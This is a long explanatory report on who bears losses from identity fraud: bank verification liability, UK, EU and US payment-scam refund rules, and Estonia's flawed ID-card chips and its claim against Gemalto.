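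Whether the bank should be liable depends heavily on how good the available checks are. If a bank could stop nearly all impostors for one more euro per customer, leaving the loss with Ana would be hard to defend. But if skilled forgers get through whatever the bank does, a duty of care would lead to expensive litigation and prevent little fraud. FinCEN recommends live video or audio checks but acknowledges that criminals can sometimes fake the responses.

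### When someone else does the check

Many banks do not examine the passport themselves. The legal effect of that depends on who does it.

US law offers real protection for one arrangement. Suppose a customer of a stockbroker wants to open a savings account, and the bank relies on the identity check that the broker has already done. If the broker got it wrong, regulators will not hold the bank responsible, provided that:

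- the bank's reliance was reasonable in the circumstances;
- the broker has a federal financial regulator and must run its own anti-money-laundering programme;
- the broker has contracted to certify every year that it runs that programme and will carry out the agreed checks.

This is a reliance rule, like Utah's rule for app developers, and it protects the bank only against its regulators. It doesn't prevent anyone from suing, though a court deciding a negligence claim might treat compliance as evidence of care.

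A verification vendor is usually not a regulated financial institution, so using one doesn't give the bank that protection. The vendor acts as the bank's agent, and its mistakes count as the bank's. US regulators recently issued an order letting banks collect customers' Social Security numbers from third parties, which the law firm Davis Polk expects to make online accounts easier to offer. In September 2026, FinCEN and the banking regulators explained how banks may accept mobile driving licences and other government-issued digital credentials. The bank remains responsible for the result under both changes.

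EU law has no equivalent of the American protection. A bank may rely on a check by another regulated firm, but it remains ultimately responsible under the 2015 directive that currently applies. The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, keeps that rule and makes it directly binding in every member state. UK regulations also leave the relying firm liable.

The new regulation is even stricter about outsourcing. The bank must notify its supervisor before a vendor starts work, and it remains fully liable for whatever the vendor does or fails to do. It must not outsource the decision to accept a customer. If the vendor's software returns "pass" and the bank opens the account automatically, the bank has still made the decision.

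### Fines, and who ends up paying them

Recent fines show that a bank's checks usually have to be very poor before a regulator acts. In July 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined the online bank Monzo £21.1 million for weak controls against financial crime. Forgers did not need AI to get past these controls, because Monzo had accepted obviously implausible addresses, including Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street and Monzo's own office. It had also opened accounts for more than 34,000 high-risk customers after the regulator had told it to stop.

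OKX, the exchange that the reporter's fake passport had fooled, paid far more. In February 2025 the company behind it pleaded guilty in New York to running an unlicensed money transmitting business and agreed to pay more than $504 million. For years it had served American customers it officially excluded, many of whom traded without any identity check. Prosecutors quoted an employee who advised a would-be customer in the United States to enter a random country. The penalty was for those practices, so it doesn't show what a regulator would impose on an exchange that ran a decent check but was fooled by a better forgery.

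In July 2026 DNB, the Dutch central bank, fined ABN AMRO €8.5 million because its investigations of high-risk customers lacked depth. The fine was not for the accounts opened with deepfakes. Regulators generally punish bad systems, and a bank that discovers a fraud through its own review and reports it to the police is in a much better position than one that ignored the signs.

A bank that has paid a fine or compensated someone may try to recover the money from its vendor. Contracts vary, and large banks can negotiate, but vendors' standard terms tend to be similar. The vendor promises to provide the service with reasonable skill, but not to catch every fake. It excludes indirect losses and limits its total liability to the fees the client paid over the previous twelve months. It may agree to indemnify the client in full or up to a higher limit, but usually only for data leaks and patent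 disputes. Losses from a wrong "pass" normally come under the ordinary limit, and under the contract the client alone decides whom to accept.

A bank that buys 200,000 checks a year at €1.50 each pays €300,000, which is the most it can recover in a year under such a contract. That would cover one €8,000 loss, but a fine on the scale of Monzo's would be about eighty times the limit. Even for the small claim, the bank would have to prove a breach. If the vendor had promised to stop 98% of false documents and did so, it would not be in breach, because the fake in Ben's name would be among the 2% that the bank had agreed to accept.

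English law may prevent a company from recovering a fine from someone else. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), the Court of Appeal refused to let the supermarket chain Safeway recover a competition penalty from the directors and employees who had allegedly caused it, because the penalty was for the company's own wrong. A bank that tried to pass a KYC fine to its vendor would have to explain why its case is different. Banks can negotiate for the vendor to keep evidence, retest old files when a new kind of fake appears and help with investigations, which is more useful than a higher liability limit.

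### The account in Ben's name

The bank that opened the account in Ben's name is accountable first to its regulator. One failed check does not prove that the bank's system was inadequate, and a fine is unlikely if the bank ran reasonable tests. A fine would be more likely if the bank had accepted many such accounts or ignored its vendor's warnings. Either way, the bank can't defend itself by saying that the vendor approved the document.

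Ana has a weak claim against the bank if she can prove only that it accepted a fake document. She would probably lose in England and in most American states, while in EU countries the outcome depends on national law. She would be wise to look for evidence about what happened after the account was opened. FinCEN lists rapid transactions on a new account and withdrawals straight after a deposit as reasons for a closer look. If another victim had reported the account on Monday and the bank let Ana's money leave on Wednesday, a Dutch court might well find that the bank should have acted, though an English court probably would not.

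Ana would need the bank's records to get that evidence, and banks rarely release them without a court order. Banks are also not allowed to tell customers or outsiders that they have reported someone for suspected money laundering. Rules that require payment firms to refund victims of certain frauds spare them this search, and will often be worth more to Ana than a negligence claim.

Ben owes the bank nothing, because he never agreed to open an account. The bank may at first refuse to believe him, since its records contain his real passport details and a face that its software matched to his photo. He can ask for a copy of the selfie under the GDPR and require the bank to correct its records.

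The bank's own loss is small. The account was probably never overdrawn, so the bank has lost only the cost of investigating and closing it, unless a court or a refund rule makes it pay Ana. It could claim that cost from the impostor, as ABN AMRO did, if the police find out who that was.

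## Payment fraud: rules that fix in advance who repays the victim

To win a lawsuit against the bank that held the account in Ben's name, Ana would have to find out what the bank knew before it let her money leave the account. Victims in the UK usually don't have to do this, because since October 2024 payment firms there have had to repay most people whom fraudsters tricked into making a bank transfer, even if no firm did anything wrong. Payment law has taken loss-allocation rules like this one further than any other field in which identity checks matter.

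In an authorised push payment scam, the payer orders the transfer, but someone has deceived her about who will receive the money or what it is for. An unauthorised payment is one the account holder never ordered, for example because a thief broke into the account. Banks in Europe and the US have long had to refund most unauthorised payments from consumers' accounts, while scam victims usually bore the loss.

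### How the UK scheme works

Many large British banks had promised to repay scam victims under a voluntary code. Repayment is now mandatory, and the firm that received the money shares the cost with the firm that sent it, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

Suppose a man loses £5,000 to a caller posing as a police officer. He reports the scam to his own bank, which normally has five business days to decide whether to reimburse him. That period pauses while the bank waits for information, but the bank must decide within 35 business days. It may deduct an excess of up to £100. If it deducts the full £100, it pays him £4,900, then collects half of that, £2,450, from the bank where the fraudster had the account. The man doesn't have to deal with the fraudster's bank himself.

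The equal split gives the receiving bank a reason to be careful about whom it accepts as a customer. KYC rules already require it to check its customers, but English courts don't let fraud victims who aren't its customers sue it for checking poorly. Under the scheme, the receiving bank pays half of the reimbursement without anyone having to prove that its checks were inadequate.

The maximum mandatory refund is £85,000 per claim, though Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025) notes that banks may choose to pay more. Someone who loses a £120,000 house deposit may therefore have to bear at least £35,000 of the loss.

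A bank can refuse a customer who took part in the fraud. It can also refuse one who was grossly negligent, which means far more careless than an ordinary person who makes a mistake. The bank has to prove this, and it may consider only whether the customer:

- paid attention to a specific warning from the bank or the police;
- reported the scam promptly;
- answered the bank's reasonable questions;
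- reported the scam to the police or agreed that the bank could do so.

If a customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves, a bank cannot charge them the excess or refuse to repay them on the grounds that they took too little care.

The scheme covers transfers between UK accounts by individuals, small businesses and small charities. It excludes card payments, cash, transfers abroad and disputes that don't involve a scam, such as one with a builder who did poor work.

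### What the scheme has paid

Victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, in the 18 months to 31 March 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which designed the scheme. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. The average refund was about £1,050, so the £85,000 limit doesn't affect most victims.

Consumers made about 438,300 claims, and the 88% figure covers only the 301,500 that qualified. The figure is also slightly unfair to the banks, because the regulator counts the £100 excess and losses above the limit as money not repaid.

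Frontier Economics, a consultancy, evaluated the scheme's first year for the regulator. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction in payment fraud* (2026) summarises the findings. The overall repayment rate rose from 54% to 65%, and the rate for claims within the scheme reached 97%. The overall rate is much lower because it includes the many scams that fall outside the scheme, so it is the better guide for someone who doesn't yet know whether their claim qualifies.

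The evaluation also found about 35,000 fewer scams a year. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* reports that losses on Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers, fell by around 21%, or £73 million a year.

However, losses were already falling before the scheme began. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* puts them 18% lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier, so a simple before-and-after comparison would give the scheme too much credit. The differences between firms are better evidence that it worked. In early 2024, fraud rates by value at smaller receiving firms were 41 times those at the 14 largest banking groups. The firms with the worst records then improved most, as one would expect once accepting fraudsters as customers began to cost money.

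### Does a guaranteed refund make people careless?

The main objection to the scheme is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else pays for their mistakes. A buyer who expects a refund may not check the seller. Dishonest customers may also report scams that never happened. Both problems lead to higher charges or slower payments for careful customers.

Suppose ten minutes of checking would cut a buyer's risk of losing £1,000 from 2% to 1%. Without a refund, the check is worth £10 to her, which is 1% of £1,000. Under the scheme she would lose only the £100 excess, so the check is worth £1 to her. The two banks would each lose £450, so the same reduction in risk is worth £4.50 to each of them. The total is still £10, but the scheme has moved most of the incentive from the buyer to the banks.

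Whether that is an improvement depends on who can prevent fraud more easily. The buyer can ask the seller questions, but that does little against a professional liar. Her bank can see that the payment is unusual for her, and the receiving bank can see that a new account is collecting money from strangers and emptying within minutes. But banks can't judge whether a second-hand car exists or is worth the price. The case for leaving some of the risk with the payer is therefore strongest for purchase scams, which made up 73% of cases in the first half of 2024, according to Plenitude Consulting.

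The regulator reports no sign that people have become significantly less cautious. Its main evidence is that banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026. This is weak evidence, because banks can reject a claim on this ground only if the customer was grossly negligent. A buyer who has stopped checking sellers would normally still get a refund, so their claim would not be among the rejections.

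The fall in scams is more persuasive. Refunds may still have made people more careless, but any resulting increase in successful scams was smaller than the combined effect of better prevention by banks and whatever trend was already under way. For policy, that matters more than whether people became more careless at all.

The evidence covers a short period. Frontier Economics could not draw conclusions about long-running scams, such as false investments, because many victims had not yet reported them when it collected its data. Investment scams accounted for 4% of cases but 25% of losses in early 2024. People may also take time to learn that they can expect a refund.

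### EU law today: PSD2

The EU's current rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), known as PSD2. Under these rules, who repays the victim depends on whether the payer authorised the payment.

If a customer did not authorise a payment, her bank must refund her by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud and reports them to the authorities. If she denies having authorised a payment, the bank must prove that it was properly authenticated and that no technical fault affected it. That may not be enough, because a record that the correct password was entered doesn't prove who entered it.

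The bank must also require strong customer authentication for most online payments, which means checking at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint or face. EU law will require banks to accept state digital wallets for this step.

The customer's share of an unauthorised loss depends on her own behaviour and the bank's. If a thief takes €3,000:

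- she loses nothing if the bank failed to require strong authentication, unless she herself acted fraudulently;
- she loses at most €50 if the bank did require it and she was merely careless;
- she can lose the whole €3,000 if the bank required it and she was grossly negligent.

These rules protect customers well when an identity check fails. If a fraudster uses an AI-generated face to register a new phone on a customer's account and then empties the account, the customer did not authorise the payments. The bank has to refund her even though its software recorded a match. The bank may have a claim against its verification vendor, but her refund does not depend on it.

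According to A&O Shearman's *Combatting payment account fraud*, PSD2 gives no refund to a payer who was tricked by an impersonator into authorising a payment. The results can be arbitrary. If a caller talks a customer into reading out a code and then orders the transfer himself, the payment is unauthorised, and the bank must refund it unless it can show gross negligence by the customer. If he talks her into ordering the transfer herself, the payment is authorised and the loss is normally hers. National courts have disagreed about cases in between, such as a customer who taps "approve" believing that she is cancelling a payment.

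### Checking the payee's name

In case C-245/18 (2019), a payment had gone to an account that did not belong to the intended company. The EU Court of Justice held that banks could execute a transfer by the account number alone, so neither bank was liable for failing to notice that the name did not match.

EU law has now closed much of that gap. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a euro transfer goes out, and warn the payer if the two don't match. The payer can still go ahead, but then normally bears the risk. If the bank fails to make the check and the money goes to the wrong person as a result, the bank must refund it.

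The name check works against a fraudster who sends a false invoice in a real company's name but with his own account number. It does not help if the account itself is in a false name, because the receiving bank compares the name the payer enters with its own records, which are only as reliable as the identity check it ran when it opened the account.

### The EU's new Payment Services Regulation

The EU is about to replace most of these rules. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* announced the November 2025 political agreement on a Payment Services Regulation, and negotiators settled the wording in April 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the text on 29 October by 27 votes to none, according to its voting results, cited in Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's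 *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of the final vote.

The regulation is not yet law. It will probably apply from late 2028, 21 months after it enters into force, and its extension of the name check to all transfers will apply six months later.

The biggest change for victims covers fraud in which someone poses as the customer's own bank. Under Article 59 of the April text from the Council of the EU (2026), the bank must refund a consumer in full if the fraudster used a channel that appeared to belong to the bank, such as its phone number or email address. The consumer must tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or justify a refusal, and it can refuse only if it proves fraud or gross negligence by the consumer.

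Article 59 covers only fraudsters who pose as the customer's bank. In 2024 the European Parliament voted to include those posing as other organisations, but they were left out of the final text. The Portugal Brief points out that Article 59 excludes someone who poses as a relative on WhatsApp, a police officer, a courier or an investment adviser. The UK scheme covers all of these.

The narrower rule, which covers only impersonation of the bank, gives banks a reason to prevent misuse of their names and phone numbers. They can do much less about a message from someone pretending to be the victim's son. But if the aim is to make banks close fraudsters' accounts, it doesn't matter whom the fraudster impersonated, because the stolen money passes through a bank account either way.

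The regulation partly addresses this by making both banks watch for fraud. Before a transfer leaves, the payer's bank must analyse it for signs of fraud and suspend it if there are objective reasons for suspicion. If the bank fails to do so, the payer bears no loss. The receiving bank must also analyse the payment before letting its customer use the money. It may send the money back if it has objective reasons for suspicion, and must do so if those reasons are "clear and incontrovertible". If it fails to return the money when it must, the payer again bears no loss.

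Article 83 lets victims rely on these duties without first seeing the banks' files. If the victim's bank cannot show her that both it and the receiving bank analysed the transaction, it must refund her. It can then recover the money from the receiving bank if that bank was at fault. But the banks only have to show that they ran the analysis, and they will usually meet that requirement even if their system wrongly found nothing suspicious. How much Article 83 helps victims will depend on technical standards for monitoring that the EU's banking authority has yet to write.

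### When an online platform has to repay the bank

Many payment scams start with a post or advertisement on an online platform. In the UK the banks pay for these scams and the platform contributes nothing. The new EU regulation gives the banks a limited right of recourse against platforms.

A platform must compensate a bank for refunds that resulted from illegal content if the platform lost its liability exemption under the Digital Services Act because it knew about the content and didn't remove it quickly.

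For example, a bank tells a social network about a page that imitates the bank and lists a false helpline. The network leaves the page up for two weeks. In the second week a customer calls the number, and the person who answers persuades her to transfer €5,000. If the helpline counts as a channel attributed to the bank, the bank must refund her, and it can then claim the €5,000 from the network. If the network had removed the page within a few hours of the warning, it would owe nothing. Platforms do not have to search for fraud, so in most cases they will become liable only after someone reports it to them.

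The bank can use this right only for refunds of unauthorised payments and refunds under Article 59. It can't use the right to recover money from the platform when it repays a customer because a bank failed to monitor the payment. The victim doesn't have this right and has to rely on her existing claims under national law and the Digital Services Act.

CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, criticises the regulation for imposing weaker duties to cooperate against fraud on platforms and other companies outside the payment industry. For instance, only telecoms companies and very large platforms and search engines must set up a dedicated channel for exchanging information with banks, so a medium-sized marketplace doesn't have to.

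### The United States: two sets of rules

American law also separates authorised from unauthorised payments, but it has different rules for different payment systems.

Regulation E, which implements the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers consumers' debit cards, payment apps and most other electronic transfers. A customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50, and one who takes longer loses at most $500. If she hasn't reported the theft within 60 days of the first bank statement that shows it, she can also lose everything the thief takes after that until she reports it. Carelessness does not increase these amounts. Someone who wrote her PIN on her card and reported its theft within two business days could lose everything in the EU but at most $50 in the US.

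Regulation E protects only against unauthorised transfers. A bank has to refund a customer if a fraudster tricks her into revealing her password and then makes the payment himself, but not if he tricks her into making the payment herself.

Wire transfers, which Americans use for large payments, have traditionally come under state law instead, in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. A bank must normally refund a wire that its customer did not authorise. But if the two agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the customer bears the loss. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies to Consumer Wire Fraud* (2025) describes this as the test that courts have used for years. The customer can avoid the loss only by proving that the thief did not get access through her or someone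 she had trusted with her account.

A judge decides whether the bank's security procedure was reasonable, considering the customer's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what other banks do. In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves took about $589,000 from a construction company in Maine. The bank's software flagged the payments as highly unusual, but nobody at the bank acted on the warnings. A federal appeals court found the procedure unreasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), thieves wired $440,000 out of an escrow company's account. The company had declined a system that required two employees to approve each payment, and another appeals court ruled that it had to bear the loss.

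Both victims were businesses, which can weigh security options and hire advisers. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, wants a different rule for consumers. She sued Citibank in January 2024, alleging that it failed to protect customers whose accounts fraudsters broke into and wrongly refused to refund wire transfers.

The 1978 act excludes wires, but she argues that a consumer's wire has three stages: the customer's bank takes money from the account, it sends the money to another bank, and that bank credits the recipient. She says the exclusion covers only the second stage, so Regulation E protects the customer at the first. In January 2025, a federal judge in Manhattan accepted that the exclusion does not prevent liability for the first stage. Orrick (2025) reports that a federal appeals court agreed that September to review the ruling and that the rest of the case is on hold.

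If a hacker wires $40,000 out of a customer's account and she reports it the next day, she might lose all of it under Article 4A but no more than $50 under Regulation E. Banks that mishandle claims could also owe three times the damages, according to Adams and Reese's *Does Regulation E Apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers*, which cites an earlier appeals court decision that reached the opposite conclusion. At the hearing on 6 April 2026, the judges seemed responsive to Citibank's argument that the exclusion covers the whole wire (Perera, *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'*, 2026). They had not ruled by 4 May (Cozen O'Connor, *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies*, 2026).

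### Ana's €8,000 under each set of rules

In the table, Ana has lost 8,000 in the local currency and paid from an account in the same country as the one in Ben's name.

| Rules | Ana's refund | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| UK scheme | £7,900 | The two banks, £3,950 each, and Ana £100 |
| EU law today | Nothing | Ana |
| New EU regulation | Nothing, or €8,000 if a bank neglected its duties | Ana, or a bank at fault |
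| US law | Nothing | Ana |

In the UK, Ana would be an ordinary victim of a purchase scam. Her bank might call it a civil dispute with a seller who failed to deliver, but the false identity and the emptied account would show that it was fraud. The bank could refuse to repay her if it had specifically warned her that this payment looked like a scam and she had been grossly negligent in ignoring the warning. The kind of general fraud notice that banks show before many transfers shouldn't be enough.

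The bank that accepted an artificial face with Ben's passport would pay half the refund and could probably recover little of that from its verification vendor. The marketplace whose badge reassured Ana would pay nothing under the scheme.

Ana lives in the EU, where PSD2 gives her no refund because she ordered the transfer herself. The name check doesn't help either, because the seller had used Ben's passport for both the badge and the bank account. The name on the profile would have matched the name on the account, which, if anything, would have reassured her.

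Article 59 of the new regulation would still not cover her, because the fraudster posed as a seller. She should ask her bank for evidence that both banks analysed the payment. If her bank can't provide it, she gets the whole €8,000 back. If it can, her claim depends on whether one of the banks ignored a warning. One earlier complaint about the account in Ben's name would probably allow the receiving bank to return her money but not oblige it to. Several matching complaints and a call from the police might well oblige it to.

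If her bank did refund her because of missing monitoring, it could recover the money from the receiving bank but not from the marketplace under the new right of recourse. The bank could pursue the marketplace only under national law, even if other buyers had reported the seller and the marketplace had left the listing up.

In the US, the outcome of the Citibank case would not affect Ana, because nobody broke into her account. She would also have little hope of recovering her money from the receiving bank. In *Studco v. 1st Advantage* (2025), fraudsters tricked a company into sending more than $550,000 to an account in somebody else's name. A federal appeals court held that the receiving credit union could rely on the account number alone, because it did not actually know that the names differed. Ana could not even point to differing names, because the name on her transfer matched the account.

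## Estonia's flawed identity cards: a state's claim against its supplier

The fraudster in Ana's case got past two checks with a scan of Ben's passport. A scan would not have let him log in as an Estonian, because the chip in an Estonian identity card proves the holder's identity with a secret key. In August 2017 the state learned that the chips in about two thirds of its cards had generated weak keys, which a well-funded attacker could work out. It repaired the cards itself, then spent more than three years trying to recover money from Gemalto, the company that made the cards.

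### How the keys went wrong

Each card has one pair of keys for logging in and another for signing documents. Each pair has a private key, which should never leave the chip, and a public key, which anyone may see. When the holder types a PIN, the chip signs a message with the private key, and the website checks that signature with the public key. Estonian law treats a document signed this way as equivalent to one signed by hand.

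The cards used RSA, in which the chip generates two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and multiplies them to get *N*, which is part of the public key. Anyone who could work out *p* and *q* from *N* could also compute the private key. If the primes are random and about 300 digits long, no ordinary computer can recover them from *N* in a useful time.

Finding such large primes is hard work for a small chip, as the Estonian software company Cybernetica explains in its account of the case. The chips' German manufacturer, Infineon, had therefore used a shortcut. Its software looked only for primes of this form:

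*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

Here *M* is a fixed number, the product of many small primes, while *k* and *a* are random. "Mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*. A number of this form is never divisible by any of the small primes in *M*, so the chip spends less time testing candidates that aren't prime. But few primes have this form. If *M* were only 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, dividing a large prime by *M* could leave any of 48 remainders, but the formula would produce only 12 of them. The real *M* had nearly 300 digits, and the formula left out almost every prime the chip could have picked.

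A team led by Czech researchers noticed the pattern and named the flaw ROCA. They estimated that working out one key of the length Estonia used would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing power. Copying all roughly 750,000 cards would have cost at least $15 billion, but a company director's signature might well be worth $40,000 to a criminal. An attacker would have needed neither the card nor its PIN, according to Postimees' *Criminals could have theoretically made digital clones*.

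### A warning that came late

The researchers told Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) about the flaw on 30 August 2017. RIA informed the public on 5 September in *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017) and called the risk theoretical. The same day, Gemalto confirmed the flaw to the police, who issue the cards, after they asked.

Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, said that Infineon had discovered the flaw in February and that neither Infineon nor Gemalto had told the state (IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*). European authorities did circulate a confidential memo. But according to *sec-certs* (2023), a paper on security certification, it named the company that had integrated the platform rather than the chip's maker, and Estonian officials did not realise that it concerned their cards.

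RIA's review, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), concluded that both the suppliers and the international warning system had failed. It found that the warning system was better suited to incidents that had already done damage than to weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited.

### Suspension and renewal

Nearly 5,000 public and private services relied on the card. In *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification*, a thesis that draws on interviews with 41 Estonian experts, Valtna-Dvořák (2020) writes that cancelling the cards at once would have disrupted health systems, tax services, payments and work between government offices. Web browsers stopped trusting the Dutch certificate company DigiNotar after a break-in in 2011, but Estonians could not drop their card issuer in the same way because no other state could issue their cards.

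The state therefore left the weak keys in use for two more months while it prepared a repair, and held local elections with internet voting in October. At midnight on 3 November, days after the full research was due to be published, the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. A certificate is an electronic statement that a public key belongs to a named person, and services reject a card without a valid one. Revocation would have been final, but suspension let holders renew their certificates.

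The cards could be renewed because their chips also contained software for elliptic-curve cryptography, which the flaw did not affect. An update made each chip generate new keys with that software. Holders could install the update at a police office or at home with a card reader. Cybernetica estimated that replacing every card would have taken a year or more. About 35,000 people who needed the card for their work, such as doctors and officials, got the update first (Global Voices).

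By the end of March 2018, holders had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95% of those in electronic use, according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). That implies about 26,000 missed the deadline. On 1 April the state revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 cards. Owners had apparently never used most of these cards online. The cards themselves remained valid as identity and travel documents.

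Critics have since argued that the law required the state to revoke the certificates sooner and did not allow people to renew suspended ones remotely. Following this stricter reading might have reduced the risk of a copied identity, but it would have required several hundred thousand people to go to police offices.

RIA knew of no case of anyone misusing the flaw. A signature made with a copied key looks exactly like a genuine one, so RIA would probably have learned of any misuse only if a victim had noticed something wrong. Still, the attack was expensive, and criminals had cheaper ways to steal. Arnis Parsovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, pointed out that dozens of people a month were losing money to phishing attacks on Estonia's phone-based identity tools (Harrik).

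### The repair bill

Card holders received a working card but no compensation. Most had lost only some time, or access to online services until they renewed. The companies and offices that accepted the card had to adapt their systems to the new keys. RIA gave them test cards for this, but the bill it sent to the government did not include the cost of their work.

The crisis cost Estonia's Information System Authority €1,115,616, according to *ID card crisis cost Information System Authority €1 million*, a report by the country's public broadcaster, ERR. The money went to software development by outside companies, a public information campaign, a bigger helpline and extra staff costs. This is about €2.26 for each renewed card, not counting the police's own costs. Taxpayers paid first, and whether they got anything back depended on the state's contract with Gemalto.

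### Keys made outside the chip

While dealing with ROCA, officials were also looking into an older problem. In February 2017, Parsovs had told RIA that he had found two cards with the same public key, which should never happen. RIA doubted him at first, but asked Cybernetica to investigate after the ROCA crisis. The authorities announced the result in May 2018.

Gemalto's system had generated the private keys of 74,581 cards outside the chip and copied them onto the cards, according to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*. About 12,500 of those cards were still in use. The contract required the chip to generate the key itself and never release it. Cybernetica suspected that Gemalto wanted to save time, since a chip can take minutes to make a key.

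A private key that has existed outside the chip may have been copied there, and anyone with a copy can use it without having to calculate the key. Parsovs (2020) reports in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* that in several cases the manufacturer had put the same private key into different people's cards, so those people could have impersonated each other. The police found no sign of misuse. Security audits had missed the practice for five years, which suggests that a buyer can't rely on audits to learn whether a supplier is keeping its promises.

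Gemalto denied the violation. Krista Aas, deputy head of the police, said that Cybernetica's analysis showed the breach could have happened only with the contractor's knowledge and deliberate action.

### What the state claimed

The police decided to bring a separate claim for each breach, because the questions were legally and technically complicated.

In September 2018 the police made their largest claim, asking the Harju County Court for a contractual penalty of €152 million over the keys made outside the chip (ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto*). Later that year they claimed about €300,000 because the contract required Gemalto to pass on the warning about ROCA immediately and it had not done so (ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto*). The police also sought compensation for the costs that ROCA had caused, with demands ranging from €20 million in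 early 2018 to the €1.5 million reported in ERR News' *PPA say no to ID card compromise, Gemalto still hope for*.

The amounts Estonia claimed bear little relation to the number of cards. Its claim over the late warning came to about 40 cents for each of the 750,000 cards with the ROCA flaw. Its €152 million claim over keys made outside the chip came to about €2,000 for each of 74,581 cards. Some news reports wrongly link the €152 million to the ROCA flaw, which makes it look as if Estonia tried to charge Gemalto that much for Infineon's mistake.

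Gemalto responded by taking the police to court. In February 2021 the two sides settled, and Gemalto agreed to pay the state €2.2 million, about 1.4% of the largest claim.

### Why the settlement was so small

The parties settled, so no court ruled on whether Gemalto had broken the contract. A contractual penalty is a sum that the parties fix in advance for a particular breach, and the claimant doesn't have to prove any loss. That suited the claim over keys made outside the chip, because nobody could show that a thief had copied one.

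However, Estonian law lets a court reduce an unreasonably high penalty. The court considers how much of the contract the debtor performed and what legitimate interest the claimant had in the penalty. Gemalto could have pointed out that there was no known victim and compared the claim with the price of the cards. The state's next five-year card contract, with the French company Idemia, was worth about €40 million, according to ERR News' *Supreme Court rejects appeal of ID-card producer regarding public tender*, so the claim was nearly four times as much.

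The police were apparently willing to accept far less even before they sued. Gemalto (2018) called the claim "totally out of proportion" to the sum the police had offered in settlement talks. Gemalto had an interest in saying so, but the eventual payment fits its account better than the idea that the police seriously expected to receive €152 million.

The state's claims over ROCA had a different weakness, because compensation, unlike a penalty, requires proof that the breach caused a loss. The state's contract was with Gemalto, but Infineon had designed the faulty software. The police could show that Gemalto had stayed silent, but even after a prompt warning the state would have had to write the update, run the campaign and renew the cards. An earlier warning would have given it more time but probably saved only part of the cost.

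The €2.2 million from Gemalto is about twice RIA's bill, so it may have covered much of what the state spent on the repair, depending on police and litigation costs. The repair took only seven months from the researchers' warning, mainly because Estonia had already built a way to update cards remotely. Gemalto's money arrived, at the earliest, almost three years after the renewal ended. A state that can't fix its cards until its supplier pays would leave people without a digital identity for that long.

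Estonia has since gone back to the same corporate group. Thales, the French company that bought Gemalto in 2019, makes the newest cards under an eight-year agreement. Their software can be updated without replacing the card, according to Biometric Update's *Thales develops upgradeable eID for Estonia*. The police expect to be ready by 2030 to switch to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers, and say that cards already issued remain secure (Daily Baltic's *Estonia aims to issue quantum-resistant ID cards by 2030* (2026)). If progress in code-breaking forced an earlier switch, Thales would not necessarily be at fault, and the state could charge it for the work only if the agreement put that risk on the supplier.

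### If Ben had held one of these cards

Suppose Ben was Estonian, the marketplace and the bank accepted his national identity card instead of a passport scan, and the fraudster had worked out his private key. Both companies would have received mathematically valid proof that Ben was opening the account. Neither could have spotted a forgery, because there was no fake face or document to inspect.

Ben would have been in a worse position than he is with the passport, where he can ask for the selfie and show that the face is not his. A signature made with his key would have been strong evidence against him. After September 2017 he could at least have cited the state's announcement. Before that, a bank or a judge would have had little reason to believe that anyone else could sign as him.

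Gemalto's contract was with the state, so Ben and Ana could not claim under its penalty clauses. They would have needed a claim against the state or the certificate's issuer. EU law now specifies when a state must suspend a compromised identity scheme and who must compensate the people it harms.

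## The European Digital Identity Wallet: liability under eIDAS

When Estonia suspended 760,000 identity cards in 2017, it had to work out largely by itself how fast to act and who would pay. The EU's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, now sets rules on both questions for the European Digital Identity Wallet, a new form of state-backed identity. Legislators amended the regulation in April 2024 to require every member state to offer a wallet.

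The wallet is a phone app that stores the user's identity data, such as her name and date of birth, and electronic versions of documents such as a driving licence or a diploma. She can show a website only the information it needs, for example that she is over 18, and can sign contracts electronically with the same legal force as a handwritten signature. The wallet is free for individuals and voluntary, and services may not disadvantage people who decline to use it.

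### Who provides what

A state may build the wallet itself, commission a company to build it, or recognise a wallet that a company offers independently. The wallet provider runs the app, and an issuer checks who the applicant is and loads her identity data into it. Germany plans to keep the provider and the issuer separate, so someone harmed by a wallet there will first have to find out whether the app or the identity check failed.

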